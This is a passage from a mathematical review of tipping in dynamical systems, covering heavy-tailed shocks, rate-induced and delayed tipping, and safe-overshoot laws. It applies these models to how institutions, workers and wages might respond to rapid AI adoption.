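With $d = 1$ and $\alpha = 1.5$, the escape time is about 47 units at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about 134 at $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Halving the noise lengthens the wait by a factor of 2.8, whereas halving the Gaussian noise in the table lengthened it by a factor of 12,000. A tilt also shortens the wait less. The tilt of 0.3 that cut a Gaussian wait from $10^{22}$ to about 1,300 reduces the distance to the ridge from 1 to 0.45, which cuts the heavy-tailed wait to about 30 per cent of its original length. Reducing everyday volatility therefore protects very well against small shocks but only weakly against large ones.

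The single-jump account is a theorem about the limit of very weak noise, and studies of stronger or differently shaped noise complicate it. Several of these studies use Lévy noise, the standard model of heavy-tailed shocks. *Barrier crossing driven by Lévy noise* finds the same power-law dependence on noise strength but reports that escapes at low noise intensity take several jumps. *Lévy noise-driven escape from arctangent potential wells* (2020) finds special cases in which barrier height and width both matter, because a particle can escape through a series of short jumps as well as one long one. In *Escape driven by α-stable white noises*, asymmetric jumps raised or lowered the escape rate depending on the direction of the skew. *First exit times for Lévy-driven diffusions with exponentially light jumps* (2007) agrees with the single-jump account that escape depends on distance rather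 than barrier height when the jumps follow a power law.

In a climate model, the kind of noise also changes the route out. *Lévy-noise versus Gaussian-noise-induced Transitions in the Ghil-Sellers Energy Balance Model* (Lucarini, Serdukova and Margazoglou, 2021) applies random changes in sunlight to a model Earth that can be either warm or frozen over. With Gaussian noise, the time spent in each state grew exponentially as the noise weakened, and the planet left by the lowest pass between the two basins. With heavy-tailed noise, the time grew only as a power law, and the planet left through the nearest part of the boundary, so a defence built at the lowest pass would miss these transitions. The paper compares heavy-tailed shocks to what insurers call acts of God, such as an asteroid strike or a massive volcanic eruption.

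Real systems probably face both kinds of noise. *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems* (2025) extends Kramers' theory to this case, using the same landscape with a barrier of 0.25. It finds that gradual climbing dominates when the barrier is high and the jumps are small, and jumps dominate when their sizes are heavy-tailed. As a rough rule, the two escape rates add. If Gaussian noise alone would take 1.2 million time units on average and a jump long enough to cross the ridge arrives once in 1,000, the combined wait is about 999 units, so the Gaussian calculation barely affects the result, however accurate it is.

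For rare shocks, a simpler count is usually enough. If shocks arrive at an average rate $\nu$ and a fraction $q$ of them are large enough to cross the boundary, then

$$P = 1 - e^{-\nu q t}.$$

If a major shock hits every five years on average and one in twenty is large enough to tip the system, the average wait before it tips is 100 years, and the chance that it tips within ten years is about 9.5 per cent.

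### Shocks that cluster or persist

The count assumes that the system recovers fully between shocks, but Hastings and colleagues warn that it may not. Suppose each shock pushes the ball 0.6 to the right. One shock moves it from $-1$ to $-0.4$, and it then starts to roll back. A second shock carries it over the ridge at 0 only if the ball is still to the right of $-0.6$. The ball takes 0.54 time units to roll back that far, slightly more than one recovery time, so two shocks tip the system only if they are closer together than this. When shocks come in bursts, dangerous events are therefore more frequent than a list of single shocks and their sizes would suggest.

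A shock that lasts longer than the recovery time acts like a temporary tilt of the landscape, and the ball starts moving towards the floor of the tilted valley. If the tilt stays below the fold at 0.385, the ball stops short of the ridge and returns when the tilt ends. If the tilt exceeds the fold, the ball escapes if the tilt lasts long enough. A tilt of 0.5 has to last about five time units, or ten recovery times, to carry the ball to the old ridge.

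Kramers' formula has no term for the duration of a shock, so it misleads when disturbances are correlated over time. Suppose the tilt wanders slowly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.15. It will be above the fold about 0.5 per cent of the time, and the risk depends on how long it stays there each time. Before using the formula, an analyst has to check that shocks fade faster than the system recovers.

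### Populations and chance

In a society, part of the noise comes from individual choices that don't quite cancel out. Agent-based models can represent this by simulating many people who follow simple rules. *Statistical Analysis of Tipping Pathways in Agent-Based Models* (Helfmann, Heitzig and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which people join or leave a collective activity such as a riot. At each step, a person switches with probability 0.7 if at least half of the others are in the opposite state, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. With 50 people who all influence each other, the group moves back and forth between an inactive majority and an active one without any outside change.

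The effect of group size follows from these rules. While the majority is inactive, each person is active at the next step with probability 0.3, whatever they are doing now. The group flips when, by luck, at least half of its members are active at once. (An exact tie goes either way.)

| People | Average wait for a flip |
| --- | --- |
| 50 | about 600 steps |
| 100 | about 64,000 steps |
| 200 | about 540 million steps |

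When $N$ people act independently, the random part of their average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Kramers' formula has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator of its exponent, so the exponent grows in proportion to $N$ and the expected wait before tipping grows exponentially with $N$. In a country of millions, independent individual choices would essentially never tip a majority by chance.

Two features of real societies weaken that reassurance. First, people live in groups, and a small group can tip by chance and then tip its neighbours. Helfmann and colleagues simulated 95 people in four groups, with many ties inside each group and few between them, and found that the groups tended to tip one after another. Second, people respond to the same news, prices and products, so their random changes are correlated. If the correlation between any two people is just 0.01, the average over a million people fluctuates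 about as much as the average over 100 independent people. Adding more people barely reduces the fluctuation further, so shared shocks matter far more than private ones in a large society.

A simulation with too few agents can exaggerate how easily a society tips. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (2024) models a committed minority that tries to overturn a convention and never changes its own mind. In runs with few agents, minorities below the predicted critical size succeeded. With 10,000 agents and 1,000 time steps, the simulated critical size came within about 0.001 of the prediction. Runs that were too short made tipping look harder than it is, because even a large enough minority didn't have time to win. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports that in many configurations the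 committed minority always wins eventually, and that how much agents move around has the largest effect on how soon. In those configurations, knowing that a society can tip is not very informative without knowing how long it would take.

### Shocks during a fast change

Speed and shocks are more dangerous together than either is alone, because a lagging system sits closer to the ridge. The model with one valley and a steadily moving driver, whose critical rate is $\mu$, makes this easy to calculate. In moving coordinates its landscape has a floor at $-\sqrt{\mu-r}$ and a ridge at $+\sqrt{\mu-r}$, and the barrier between them is

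$$\Delta V = \tfrac{4}{3}(\mu-r)^{3/2}.$$

The curvature at both points is $2\sqrt{\mu-r}$ in size, so Kramers' formula gives

$$T \approx \frac{\pi}{\sqrt{\mu-r}}\exp\!\left(\frac{8(\mu-r)^{3/2}}{3\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\mu = 1$ and a noise strength of 0.5, the formula gives an escape time of about 135,000 time units when the driver is stationary, 3,700 when it moves at a quarter of the critical rate, and 190 at half the critical rate. The last figure is about a tenth too low, since the exact integral gives about 210. The formula is less accurate there because the barrier is less than four times $\sigma^2/2$, and it is useless close to the critical rate.

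Suppose the driver has to rise by 10 units. At a quarter of the critical rate, this takes 40 time units and the chance of tipping on the way is about 1 per cent. At half the critical rate, it takes only 20 time units, but the chance is about 10 per cent. Bursts of speed also raise the chance. If the driver covers the same 10 units in 40 time units but spends half the time at a rate of 0.1 and half at 0.4, the chance rises from about 1 per cent to about 3.5 per cent, although the average speed is the same.

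The escape time depends much less on speed when shocks are heavy-tailed. Raising the speed from zero to half the critical rate reduces the distance between floor and ridge from 2 to 1.41. With $\alpha = 1.5$, this cuts the escape time by about 40 per cent, while the Gaussian escape time falls by a factor of about 700. Slowing a change therefore protects well against accumulated small shocks but only modestly against a single huge one.

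A real driver usually speeds up and then slows down, so the barrier changes from moment to moment. Ritchie and Sieber (2017), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, developed an approximation for this. They start with the path that the system would follow without noise and work out the shape of the landscape around that path at each moment. From this they get a momentary escape rate $\kappa(t)$, and the chance of tipping between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ is

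$$P \approx 1 - \exp\!\left(-\int_{t_0}^{t_1}\kappa(t)\,dt\right).$$

This is the earlier probability formula with a rate, $\kappa$, that changes over time. Kramers' rate can't be used for $\kappa$ because it fails when the driver is fastest and the barrier is lowest. Ritchie and Sieber instead calculate $\kappa$ from the equation for how the probability distribution of the system's position changes over time.

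One test of the method used the one-valley model with $\mu = 1$ and a driver that rises by 6 units along an S-shaped curve. Without noise, the system tips if the driver's top speed exceeds the critical rate of 1.5. In simulations at exactly that speed, with a noise strength of about 0.63, roughly 70 per cent of runs escaped. Kramers' formula gives an estimate of less than 1 per cent for a driver that stands still for the same period. With noise, the critical rate is not a sharp threshold, because some runs tip below it and others survive at it.

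The approximation closely matched the simulations when the driver's top speed was below about 60 per cent of the critical rate. At higher speeds it overestimated the risk when noise was weak. A simpler version, which assumes that escapes are rare, underestimated the risk once the true chance of tipping exceeded about 20 per cent. Ritchie and Sieber didn't apply either version above about 84 per cent of the critical rate. Near the critical rate, the valley around the noiseless path briefly disappears, and the method assumes that the spread of possible positions adjusts to the landscape faster than it really does. So the approximation works well for moderately fast changes, but simulation is safer for very fast ones.

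Other work suggests that the combined effect occurs in more than one model. In *Quantifying combined rate- and noise-induced transitions in a multiscale system*, Deeley, Ashwin and Feudel (2026) studied a standard model of a nerve cell. They found that a change too slow to trigger the cell by itself, combined with weak noise, was exponentially more likely to trigger it than noise alone. They attribute this to the moving state and its threshold getting closer together. Noise also sometimes prevented an excursion that would have happened without it. These excursions are temporary because the cell always returns to rest. For lasting shifts, Deeley and colleagues cite a proof by Slyman and Jones that, in their example system, the most likely escape path requires less forcing from noise when the driver is also moving.

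### AI-related events as shocks

An event can displace a society's state directly, as when many people stop using a tool overnight, or it can move the driver, as when the benefit of using AI changes suddenly. The two cases call for different calculations. *Shock-induced tipping in a thermoacoustic system* (2026) reports experimental evidence of tipping by a single shock in a system where heat and sound interact. It treats a shock as rate-induced tipping with an infinitely fast change. If an event moves the driver and the driver stays there, the right calculation is the basin test.

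A sudden price cut for AI tools belongs mostly in the second group. It raises the benefit of using AI, usually lasts, and pushes in only one direction, so treating it as random noise around a fixed average would be a mistake. If the price later returns to its old level, the cut is a temporary push, and its effect depends on how long it lasts.

A market crash could affect both the driver and the average level of skill, with opposing results. Less investment could make AI tools scarcer or more expensive, which moves the driver back. Firms short of money might also stop hiring and training junior staff, which directly lowers the average level of skill. Whether the net effect is towards or away from a society that has lost its skills depends on the particular crash.

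A serious AI incident might sharply reduce use. This displaces the system's state, and the effect may fade as people forget. If governments respond with lasting restrictions, the incident also changes the driver. An incident that makes people abandon AI could also tip a society the other way, into a low-use state that persists after the tools have become safe. That would be a harm only if the high-use state is better.

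Any estimate of the chance that such events tip a society needs at least four numbers, all for the same state variable.

1. The displacement that the event causes. A researcher could compare, for instance, how much work people do without AI before and after an outage or price change, in places that it affected and similar places that it did not.
2. The time it takes for the displacement to fade, which shows whether successive events add up.
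3. How often events of each size occur, especially the largest.
4. The distance to the basin boundary in the direction of the push.

The displacement and the recovery time can be estimated from ordinary disruptions, such as outages and price changes, because these are common. The frequency of the largest events is much harder to estimate. Imkeller and Pavlyukevich cite work by Ditlevsen that estimated $\alpha$ at about 1.75 for shocks to the ice-age climate, using a record from Greenland ice with almost annual detail. Widespread use of generative AI is only about four years old. If no event large enough to tip a society has happened in that time, that is almost no evidence of safety, because the data still cannot exclude, at the usual 95 per cent level, a rate of 0.75 such events a year.

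The distance to the boundary is the hardest number to find, because a recovery shows only that the shock didn't push the system that far. The largest shock a society has recovered from gives a minimum distance, but only for the driver level and speed at the time. If the benefit of using AI has grown since then, or is now growing faster, the boundary may be closer. The distance exists only if the system has a second stable state.

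## When fast change delays tipping or avoids it

A system doesn't shift as soon as its driver passes a fold. Its old stable state has only just disappeared, so the push away from it is still weak and the system drifts slowly at first. A fast driver can therefore get well past the fold before the system collapses, and if the driver turns back soon enough, the system may not shift at all.

### How late the collapse comes

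Close to a fold, most systems behave like one simple equation once the units are right:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 + rt.$$

The driver, $rt$, rises at speed $r$ and reaches the fold at time zero. Before then, the system has a stable state at $x=-\sqrt{-rt}$ and an unstable state at $x=+\sqrt{-rt}$. The two states meet at $x=0$ and vanish, and after that $x$ can only rise.

Measuring time in units of $r^{-1/3}$ and $x$ in units of $r^{1/3}$ removes $r$ from the equation. It becomes $dy/ds = y^2 + s$, so the system follows the same curve at every steady rate of rise. *Time-Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2016) solves this equation exactly with the Airy function. A system that has been following its valley floor runs off to infinity at $s = 2.338$, a value set by the function's first zero. *Prediction of Catastrophes* (2012) gives the same number. In the original units,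 the collapse comes $2.34\,r^{-1/3}$ after the fold, when the driver is $2.34\,r^{2/3}$ past it.

| Speed $r$ | Time from fold to collapse | Driver's overshoot at collapse | Total time, if the driver starts 1 unit below the fold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 23 | 0.023 | 1,023 |
| 0.008 | 12 | 0.094 | 137 |
| 0.064 | 6 | 0.374 | 21 |

Faster change therefore tips the system at a higher level of the driver, but sooner on the calendar.

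The delay also leaves time to reverse the driver and prevent tipping. If the driver instantly drops back to 0.1 below the fold, where the ridge is at 0.316, the system recovers as long as it has not yet passed the ridge. At the slowest speed in the table, the drop has to come within about 20 time units after the driver crosses the fold, and at $r = 0.008$ within about 9. Li and colleagues stress that this window is wider when the driver moves slowly.

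### Reading a threshold off past shifts

An analyst who takes the driver's level at the moment of collapse as the threshold will overestimate the threshold, and the error grows with the driver's speed. This is dangerous when the estimate is applied to a system whose driver changes more slowly. If one system tipped at 0.094 during a fast rise, the manager of another might think that 0.05 was safe, but a system held at 0.05 will tip.

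Comparing two systems driven at different speeds but otherwise alike can correct for overshoot, the distance past the fold at which each one tips. An eightfold difference in speed makes the overshoot four times as large, so the gap between the two tipping levels is three times the slower system's overshoot. If the slower system tipped at 5.023 and the faster one at 5.094, the gap is 0.071, and the fold is about a third of that below 5.023, at 5.00. In practice, such pairs are rare, and shocks make both tipping levels less certain.

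The driver's level at collapse is even less informative if the driver has already stopped changing. Suppose the driver jumps from 1 unit below the fold to 0.25 above it and stays there. The system collapses 5.4 time units later. After a jump to only 0.01 above the fold, the collapse takes 30 time units. During that time the system appears to be coping with the new conditions, but it will tip unless the driver falls back.

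### Experiments on rate-delayed tipping

Researchers call this lag rate-delayed tipping and have measured it in devices where heat and sound reinforce each other. The air in such a device is nearly quiet until heating passes a certain level, when a loud and potentially destructive oscillation takes over.

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, used a one-metre duct with an electrically heated wire mesh inside. When they raised the power in steps and let the air settle each time, the sound jumped at about 600 watts. When they raised the voltage continuously, faster increases made the sound jump at a higher power. At 120 millivolts per second, it jumped about 470 watts above the static threshold, so that run alone would overstate the threshold by almost 80 per cent. At still faster rates, the duct stayed quiet until after the power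 had reached its final level, and then tipped.

In *Experiments and modelling of rate-dependent transition delay in a stochastic subcritical bifurcation*, Bonciolini, Ebi and colleagues (2018) ran a methane burner through 100 cycles. In each cycle, they enriched the fuel mixture over four seconds, held it for ten, made it leaner over four seconds and held it for ten more. Some mixtures produced both quiet and loud periods when held constant. During the cycles, the burner tended to stay quiet at those mixtures as the fuel got richer and loud as it got leaner.

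The experiment used only one ramp speed, so Bonciolini and colleagues compared speeds in a model of the burner, with a controller that reversed the ramp as soon as the sound passed a danger level. With a ramp five times as fast, the model reached the danger level sooner, but at a higher value of the driver. It then spent twice as long above that level and released nine times as much energy there on average. A delayed shift can do more damage because the new state has moved further from the old one by the time the system reaches it.

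These two experiments show the delay but do not test the power of 2/3, because in both devices the quiet state becomes unstable at a Hopf bifurcation, where an oscillation takes over, rather than disappearing in a fold. Li and colleagues report that experiments in various physical systems have verified a similar scaling, and *Scaling law for the slow flow of an unstable mechanical system* (2025) derives the exponents 1/3 and 2/3 near a fold in a mechanical model.

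Earlier findings about the delay are inconsistent. Pavithran and Sujith cite one study in which it depended only on the driver's starting value, and another in which noise made the tipping point highly variable. They add that the delay does not necessarily grow with speed in very turbulent systems, where fluctuations can push the system out of its old state early.

### Passing the fold and coming back

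Suppose that the driver rises past the fold, peaks at an excess of $R$ and falls back along a parabola:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x^2 + R - \kappa^2t^2.$$

A larger $\kappa$ makes the driver rise and fall faster. It is above the fold while $\kappa^2t^2 < R$, a period of length $t_e = 2\sqrt{R}/\kappa$.

The system tips if it rises above the straight line $x = \kappa t$. Long before the peak, this line runs along the valley floor, and long after the peak it runs along the ridge. On the line, $x^2$ cancels $\kappa^2t^2$, so the system moves at speed $R$ while the line rises at speed $\kappa$. If $R$ is smaller than $\kappa$, a system below the line cannot cross it and falls back into the valley as the driver retreats. If $R$ is larger than $\kappa$, the system overtakes the line and escapes. If they are equal, the system follows the line and ends on the ridge.

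The overshoot is therefore safe when $R < \kappa$. Substituting $\kappa = 2\sqrt{R}/t_e$ gives

$$R\,t_e^2 < 4.$$

An excess of 0.04 can last up to 10 time units without tipping the system, and an excess of 0.16 only 5. The condition also sets a minimum speed. With an excess of 0.04, the system tips unless the driver is moving faster than 0.016 both when it crosses the fold and when it crosses back.

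This is the inverse-square law of Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*. Their general version is

$$d\,R\,t_e^2 \le 16,$$

where $d$ is the square of the system's recovery rate divided by its distance below the fold, measured close to the fold. In the equation above, the recovery rate at a distance $D$ is $2\sqrt{D}$, so $d = 4$ and the limit on $R\,t_e^2$ is 4. The number depends on how the equation is scaled. For the ball in two valleys, the landscape near the fold is more sharply curved, and the limit is about 2.3.

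The general version needs no equation for the system. If a system at distance $D$ below the fold recovers from small disturbances at rate $\lambda$, a small overshoot is safe for a time of up to

$$t_e \approx \frac{4}{\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{D}{R}}.$$

This gives 40 years for a recovery time of five years and an overshoot a quarter as large as the starting distance. But the calculation requires knowing where the fold is, and estimates based on past shifts tend to be wrong.

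Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber tested the law on a simple model of the Indian summer monsoon. Winds from the sea bring rain, the rain releases heat over the land, and the heat strengthens the winds. Haze can weaken this cycle by reflecting sunlight. The model's monsoon shuts down permanently if the reflected share of sunlight stays above about 0.53, compared with 0.47 today. The share can exceed that threshold by 0.005 for about 30 years, or by 0.02 for about 15, without causing a shutdown, which is close to what the law predicts. The model is too simple for these figures to guide policy.

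### Where the inverse-square law fails

The law holds for small, slow overshoots. Enache, Kozak and colleagues (2024), in *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations*, show that the safe time shrinks faster once the overshoot is larger than the system's starting distance below the fold. They solve exactly the case where the driver jumps to its peak, stays there and jumps back. If the driver starts 1 unit below the fold and peaks $R$ units above it, the safe time is $(2/\sqrt{R})\arctan(1/\sqrt{R})$. This is the earlier formula for the time to reach the ridge in the sliding valley, with $R$ in place of $r-1$.

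| Excess $R$ | Safe time from the inverse-square law | Safe time for a sudden jump and return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.04 | 10 | 13.7 |
| 0.16 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

The law underestimates the safe time at the top of this table and dangerously overestimates it at the bottom. When the excess is large, the driver pushes the system the full distance of 2 from floor to ridge at a speed of roughly $R$, so the safe time is close to $2/R$. Quadrupling the excess then cuts the safe time to about a quarter, rather than the half given by the law.

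Shocks blur the line between safe and unsafe overshoots, just as they blur the critical rate. Time spent just below the fold also adds to the risk of tipping. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber find that the law still holds when noise is weak compared with the speed of the change. When noise dominates, a slow approach to the fold is almost certain to tip the system.

A system may also be pushed past its fold by another system that is tipping. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues (2026), in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems*, study a slow system that collapses and disturbs a faster one. If the disturbance depends on the slow system's level, a slower collapse keeps the fast system past its fold for longer, and the range of safe overshoots shrinks towards nothing. If the disturbance depends on how quickly the slow system changes, as when a melting ice sheet releases fresh water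 into the ocean, a slower collapse disturbs the fast system less and may never push it past its fold.

A quick return can cause a shift of its own, which Ritchie and colleagues call return tipping in their review of rate-induced tipping. Suppose the ball in the sliding landscape starts in the right valley, at $1$, and the landscape slides 1.5 units to the left. This is safe at any speed, because the ridge moves away from the ball, which settles at $-0.5$. If the landscape then jumps back, the ridge returns to $0$ and the ball is on the wrong side of it. A slow return would have been harmless. The advice to reverse as fast as possible therefore holds only if the stable state moves little as the driver retreats.

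A temporary period of cheap AI tools would be a brief push of this kind. In the model in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026), such a push can leave a population reliant on AI after the benefit of using it has returned to its old value.

### Timing or occurrence

When a driver passes a fold and stays past it, its speed affects only when the system tips and how far past the fold the driver is by then, whereas in rate-induced tipping speed determines whether the system tips at all. Speed can also determine whether the system tips when the driver crosses a fold and soon returns, but in that case slower change is more dangerous.

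| What the driver does | Slow change | Fast change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passes a fold and stays past it | tips, just past the fold | tips sooner, further past the fold |
| Passes a fold and returns | tips | may recover |
| Moves the stable state without reaching a fold | follows | may tip |

Slowing the driver therefore has a different effect in each row. In the first row, it only delays the collapse. In the earlier example, cutting the speed from 0.008 to 0.001 postponed the collapse from 137 to 1,023 time units, but the system still collapsed, and did so at a lower level of the driver. The delay helps only if people use it to stop the driver short of the fold or to move the fold. In the second row, slowing the return can turn a safe overshoot into a shift. Slowing prevents the shift by itself only in the third row.

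Comparing histories at several speeds can help separate the first row from the third. Past a fold, a faster driver reaches a higher level before the system tips. Rate-induced tipping reverses this pattern. In the sliding valley, a faster driver needed a smaller rise to tip the system. Noise-induced tipping shows the same pattern as a fold, because a slower driver gives shocks more time to act before it reaches any given level. If systems tipped at lower levels when the driver was faster, that is evidence for rate-induced tipping, but tipping at higher levels does not prove that a fold exists.

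## Testing the claim that institutions and jobs cannot keep pace

In *Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems*, Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues (2023) applied rate-induced tipping to AI. They wrote that AI development exceeds the pace of governance and regulatory institutions "by many orders of magnitude" and also outpaces the economy's natural adaptation. They argued that advanced AI could therefore cause a rate-induced transition whose harms far exceed its benefits. The claim takes up one paragraph in a list of examples that also includes coral reefs, forests and fast-growing cities, and they give no measurement of either speed. But their model can be used to work out what would have to be true for the claim to hold.

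### A gap that grows faster than it closes

The model covers any system that adapts to outside conditions. The number $E$ is the outside condition, $\epsilon$ is the condition that the system currently suits best, and $x$ measures how well the system is doing. For a government, $E$ might be what AI makes possible and $\epsilon$ what the law assumes is possible. The equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -x^2 + 1 - (E-\epsilon)^2, \qquad \frac{d\epsilon}{dt} = \alpha(E-\epsilon).$$

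The constant $\alpha$ is the adaptation rate, the fraction of the gap between system and conditions that the system closes per unit of time. With no gap, $x$ has a stable state at $1$ and a ridge at $-1$. A gap of size $g$ moves them to $\pm\sqrt{1-g^2}$, so they meet when the gap reaches 1. For larger gaps, $x$ falls without limit, which represents collapse.

If conditions change at a steady rate $r$, the gap grows by $r$ per unit of time and shrinks by $\alpha$ times its own size:

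$$\frac{dg}{dt} = r - \alpha g.$$

The gap therefore settles at $r/\alpha$. The system survives if this is less than 1, so the critical rate is $\alpha$. More generally, the critical rate is the adaptation rate multiplied by the largest gap the system can tolerate, which is 1 in this model.

Take an adaptation rate of 0.5 a year, which closes about 39 per cent of a fixed gap in twelve months.

| Rate of change per year | Gap it tends towards | What happens |
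| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | $x$ settles at 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | $x$ settles at 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | gap passes 1 after 3.6 years |
| 1 | 2 | gap passes 1 after 1.4 years |
| 2 | 4 | gap passes 1 after 0.6 years |

A rate of 0.4 is safe without shocks, but the barrier against shocks is only about a fifth as high as under constant conditions.

As with other folds, the collapse lags behind the crossing. At a rate of 0.6, if $x$ also responds on a timescale of about a year, it is still near 0.46 when the gap passes 1, and it reaches $-1$ only after about seven and a half years. Halting the change after six and a half years still prevents the collapse, because the gap then closes quickly enough, but seven years is too late. People therefore have about three years after the crossing to stop the driver.

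As in the sliding valley, a small enough total change is safe at any speed. For a system that starts with no gap, the limit on that change is at least 1. With an adaptation rate of 0.5, the system also recovers from a sudden jump of 1.5, but not from a jump of 2.

### Why poorly connected systems fail first

Governments and firms learn from one another, and Vasconcelos and colleagues model this as a network of systems. Each system adapts faster if it has more connections and if its neighbours are healthy, and a collapsed neighbour does not speed its adaptation.

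In their simulations, poorly connected systems collapse first because they adapt slowly. Well-connected ones hold out longer, then collapse as the neighbours that helped them adapt disappear. The researchers ran 30 networks of 1,000 systems each and found a critical rate above which every network collapsed completely. In a narrow range just below that rate, only some networks survived.

Dependence on neighbours also lowers the critical rate. Suppose that every system has the same number of connections and an adaptation rate of 1 when all of them are healthy. A system on its own with this adaptation rate would tip when conditions change at a rate of 1. In the network, faster change lowers every system's $x$, which slows adaptation throughout the network and so widens every system's gap. Solving for the steady state gives a critical rate of $3\sqrt{3}/8$, or about 0.65. This fits the paper's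 example, in which a ten-member network with an average adaptation rate of 1 collapses at a rate of 0.7.

If the same held for regulators, those with few partners to copy from would fail first, and their failure would weaken the rest. But the result depends on the assumption that connections only help. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that connections can also transmit shocks, so well-connected systems might tip sooner.

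### What the claim about AI would require

Nothing in the model is calibrated to AI. The researchers don't say what $x$ would be for a government, how large a gap it can tolerate or how fast it adapts. They note that scientists disagree about the evidence for such shifts even in better-studied systems, partly because data on both the driver and the outcome are scarce.

Taken literally, "many orders of magnitude" implies that institutions would already have collapsed. If AI moved only a thousand times as fast as institutions adapt, in the model's units, the gap would pass 1 in less than a day at an adaptation rate of 0.5 a year. Governments have lasted longer than that, so the comparison must be between speeds in different units, such as the pace of new AI models and the pace of new laws. Such a comparison can show that one thing happens more often than another, but not whether the gap is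 becoming dangerous.

The choice of scale can by itself determine whether the model predicts collapse. If the driver grows exponentially at rate $k$, as many measures of computing do, the gap tends towards a fixed fraction of the driver, $k/(k+\alpha)$. The gap therefore eventually passes 1, and the model predicts collapse, however small $k$ is. On a logarithmic scale, the same driver rises at the constant rate $k$, and the system survives if $k$ is below $\alpha$. Choosing between the scales requires evidence on whether each doubling of AI capability strains institutions twice as much as the one before or about the same amount.

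Assuming a fixed adaptation rate may also overstate the critical rate, because a legislature has a limited number of sitting days and so can adapt only so much in a year. If the system in the table could adapt by at most 0.3 a year, the rate of 0.4 that looked safe would push the gap past 1 after about seven years.

The type of tipping also depends on which variable is treated as the driver. With $E$ as the driver, the collapse is rate-induced, because the system has a stable state at every value of $E$. But $x$ responds only to the gap and does not affect it, so the gap can also be treated as the driver. The collapse is then ordinary threshold-crossing tipping at a gap of 1. Both descriptions are correct, and under both, slower change and faster adaptation each help. The second is probably more useful for governance, because it focuses on how far behind an institution is and how far behind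 it can safely be.

Finally, the collapse is permanent because of the equation, not because of any fact about institutions. Once $x$ falls below $-1$, it never recovers, even if the gap closes completely. A parliament that legislates ten years late may have allowed great harm, but it can still legislate. Showing that speed alone does lasting damage would require evidence that institutions lose the ability to catch up once they fall too far behind.

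### Workers who change jobs slowly

Economists have better data on how people adapt to technology, because they can observe workers moving between occupations. *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (Fan, 2025) uses such data to compare gradual automation with a rapid spread of AI.

Workers in the model choose occupations by looking ahead at wages, and they face a cost when they switch. Switching is easier between occupations that need similar skills. But new technologies tend to affect similar occupations together, so the occupations a displaced worker could most easily move to are often hurt too. To measure exposure, Fan had the AI model GPT-4o assess 19,200 tasks in 862 occupations. AI could do about 6,000 of them, which is similar to the number that older automation could do.

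In the United States from 1976 to 2019, workers' job moves responded very weakly to wages in the short run. A 10 per cent rise in one occupation's relative wage increased the relative flow of workers into it by only about 0.7 per cent a year. The response was far larger over decades.

Fan compares automation since 1985 with a counterfactual in which AI reaches the same scale by 2030. Since 1985, wages in the most exposed occupations have fallen by up to 50 per cent relative to unexposed ones, but the change was slow enough for job moves to absorb about two-thirds of the shift in demand for labour. In the counterfactual, job moves absorb less than a third of the shift at first and about another third over the following two decades. Wages in exposed occupations fall sharply until 2030 and then partly recover. Changing jobs makes up for about a third of the relative wage loss, compared with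 about half under gradual automation.

The long-run absorption is therefore roughly the same in both cases, and speed mainly determines how bad the years in between are. This is the gap formula without a ridge. As a rough example, suppose workers adjust to 10 per cent of the remaining shift each year. The backlog eventually disappears whether the shift arrives evenly over 40 years or over five, but it peaks at about a quarter of the shift in the first case and nearly 80 per cent in the second.

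This model shows no tipping because the labour market has no second state to fall into. Fan proves that the version without transition costs has only one equilibrium. The lasting part of the wage loss comes from the scale of AI and the similarity of the jobs it affects, and slow adoption would produce it too.

The model isn't strong evidence that lasting damage is impossible, though, because its assumptions leave out most of the ways a temporary loss might become permanent. In the model, workers draw new levels of productivity every period, so a long spell out of an occupation doesn't erode their skill in it. Firms' adoption of AI follows a preset path regardless of what workers do.

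### Reallocation by assumption

*GATE* (2025), an economic simulation by the research organisation Epoch AI, links spending on computing power to the share of work that AI can do, and then to economic growth, which pays for more computing power. In its two extreme cases for displaced workers, they either move smoothly to tasks that AI can't yet do or leave the labour force permanently.

The first case makes the adaptation rate $\alpha$ infinite and the second makes it zero, so the speed of automation doesn't affect the lasting outcome in either. Workers keep up with any rate of automation if reallocation is perfect, and slower automation only delays the losses if exit is permanent. So if a simulation of the second case shows a lasting fall in employment, that fall follows from the assumption of permanent exit.

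Speed would matter if some workers moved and others didn't. Epoch AI left out this partial reallocation because it would require allocating workers according to both their present productivity and the expected timing of future automation. That simplification is reasonable for studying growth, but it leaves out the part of the problem relevant to tipping.

The simulation also has a planner who chooses investment to maximise the value of consumption over time and, in the basic version, has perfect foresight. This planner wouldn't adopt AI at a speed they would later regret, unless it caused harm they don't count. Real firms don't coordinate like that, so the model can't rule out harmful speed either.

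### Automation against capital

Some models make wages depend on whether automation runs ahead of the supply of machines, which the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe as a race between automation and capital accumulation. A simple version shows why the race matters. Suppose that machines do a share $a$ of all tasks, that people do the rest, and that each worker has an amount $k$ of capital to work alongside. If tasks combine in the standard proportional way, the wage is

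$$w = \left(\frac{k(1-a)}{a}\right)^{a}.$$

With half of tasks automated and $k = 4$, the wage is 2. If automation suddenly rises to three-quarters of tasks and capital stays the same, the wage falls to 1.24, because people crowd into the remaining tasks and there are too few machines to raise output much. If capital per worker had grown to about 7.6 over the same period, the wage would not have fallen.

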